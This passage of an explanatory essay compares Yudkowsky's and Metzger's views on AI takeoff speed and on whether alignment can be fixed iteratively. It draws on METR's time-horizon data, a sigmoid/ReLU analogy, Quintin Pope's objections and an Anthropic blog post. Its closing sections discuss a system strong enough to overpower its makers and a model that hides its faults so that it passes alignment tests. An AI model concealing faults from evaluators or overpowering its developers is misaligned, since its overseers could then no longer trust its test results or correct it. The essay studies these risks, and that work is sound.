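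A steady doubling is compatible with Metzger's forecast, since he allowed for improvements "much bigger" than people could manage in a similar time. His argument about algorithms is less secure, because the pace of human discovery can't show how fast research will go once models do a good part of it.

A steady doubling also does not amount to a takeoff in days. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, but a runaway takeoff requires the doublings to get shorter. If the first took seven months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. The evidence would favour Metzger if the doubling time levelled off, and Yudkowsky if it kept falling rapidly towards zero.

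A longer time horizon is also not the same as greater general intelligence. Software tasks with checkable answers don't involve chip factories or vacuum chambers, so METR's results mostly don't test the physical limits Metzger described. His forecast was about what happens after the first human-level AI, and people still disagree about whether one exists yet.

### Is alignment impossible, or only unsolved?

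Yudkowsky claims that alignment is unsolved, which few researchers would deny, and that people will not solve it on the first attempt where failure is fatal. Most of the dispute is about the second claim. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and he writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would defeat "merely human science and engineering" if people had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

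He illustrates this with an example from AI history. Most early neural networks passed signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that made networks with many layers hard to train. During training, a correction travels backwards through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies it by at most one quarter. Leaving aside the effect of the weights, ten layers shrink it to less than a millionth. Researchers took decades to discover and popularise the ReLU, a much simpler function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It passes the correction on at full strength wherever its input is positive. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has similarly simple, robust solutions, but that people will have only the equivalent of sigmoids at the first critical attempt.

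An optimist can use the same story, because people found the better function by building networks that worked badly and trying something else. No amount of worry beforehand would have replaced that. The sigmoid's failures were harmless, though, and Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence's failures will not be.

No thread by Metzger on alignment comparable to his thread on takeoff has surfaced, so the case here for learning by fixing problems as they arise comes from his lobbying group, Alliance for the Future, and from other critics. In its 2025 submission, the group argued that AI was at an early stage, that people could only speculate about its risks, and that broad rules made without "real world experience with actual problems" would slow research for no benefit. In its manifesto, the group also claims that open-source development makes it far easier to fix security faults and prevent unintended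 behaviour, because the public can inspect the software.

That is how Metzger's old field works, but the comparison with ordinary software is imperfect. Someone reading a faulty program can often find the line that needs changing, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers, with no such line to find. Outsiders still benefit from being able to test and retrain a model they download, but nobody can recall the copies that other people already have.

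The alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives a more technical version in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He grants that new ways of making AI more capable will cause alignment problems, but calls most of these problems "ordinary engineering challenges". Progress since GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed fast but smooth to him. He expected later advances to be similar and not to break existing alignment methods completely. If he is right, developers can apply most of what they learn from one generation of models to the next.

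A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is less confident about the science. It says that a definitive solution could easily take many years, that researchers will probably not find an adequate one in time, and that they are even less likely to know if they have. The author still expects people to "muddle through" in a way that makes a good outcome likely. The post thus accepts much of Yudkowsky's description of the problem but rejects his conclusion.

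### What repair requires

People can fix a fault in an AI only if they survive it and notice it. Yudkowsky argues that they would not survive a fault on the first critical try. A slow takeoff helps, since it allows many failures too small to kill anyone, but the lessons from them have to carry over to a system strong enough to overpower its makers. Pope expects that they will, but Yudkowsky doesn't, because the stronger system can succeed at things the weaker one had no reason to try.

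Noticing the fault is also difficult. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* lists telling real solutions from fake ones as one of the three obstacles. An aligned system might pass a test 99 percent of the time, and a system that hides its faults might pass it 95 percent of the time. A developer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after a pass, put the chance of alignment at only 51 percent. Repeating the test helps only if the hidden fault has a new chance of showing each time.

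The speed of progress makes both requirements harder to meet. If developers need a year to find and correct a fault, the models' time horizon will grow to about 3.3 times its original length in that year at METR's 2025 rate, or almost 11 times if the doubling time were half as long. Models can therefore improve faster than developers can correct their faults, even if progress is smooth, as Pope expected.
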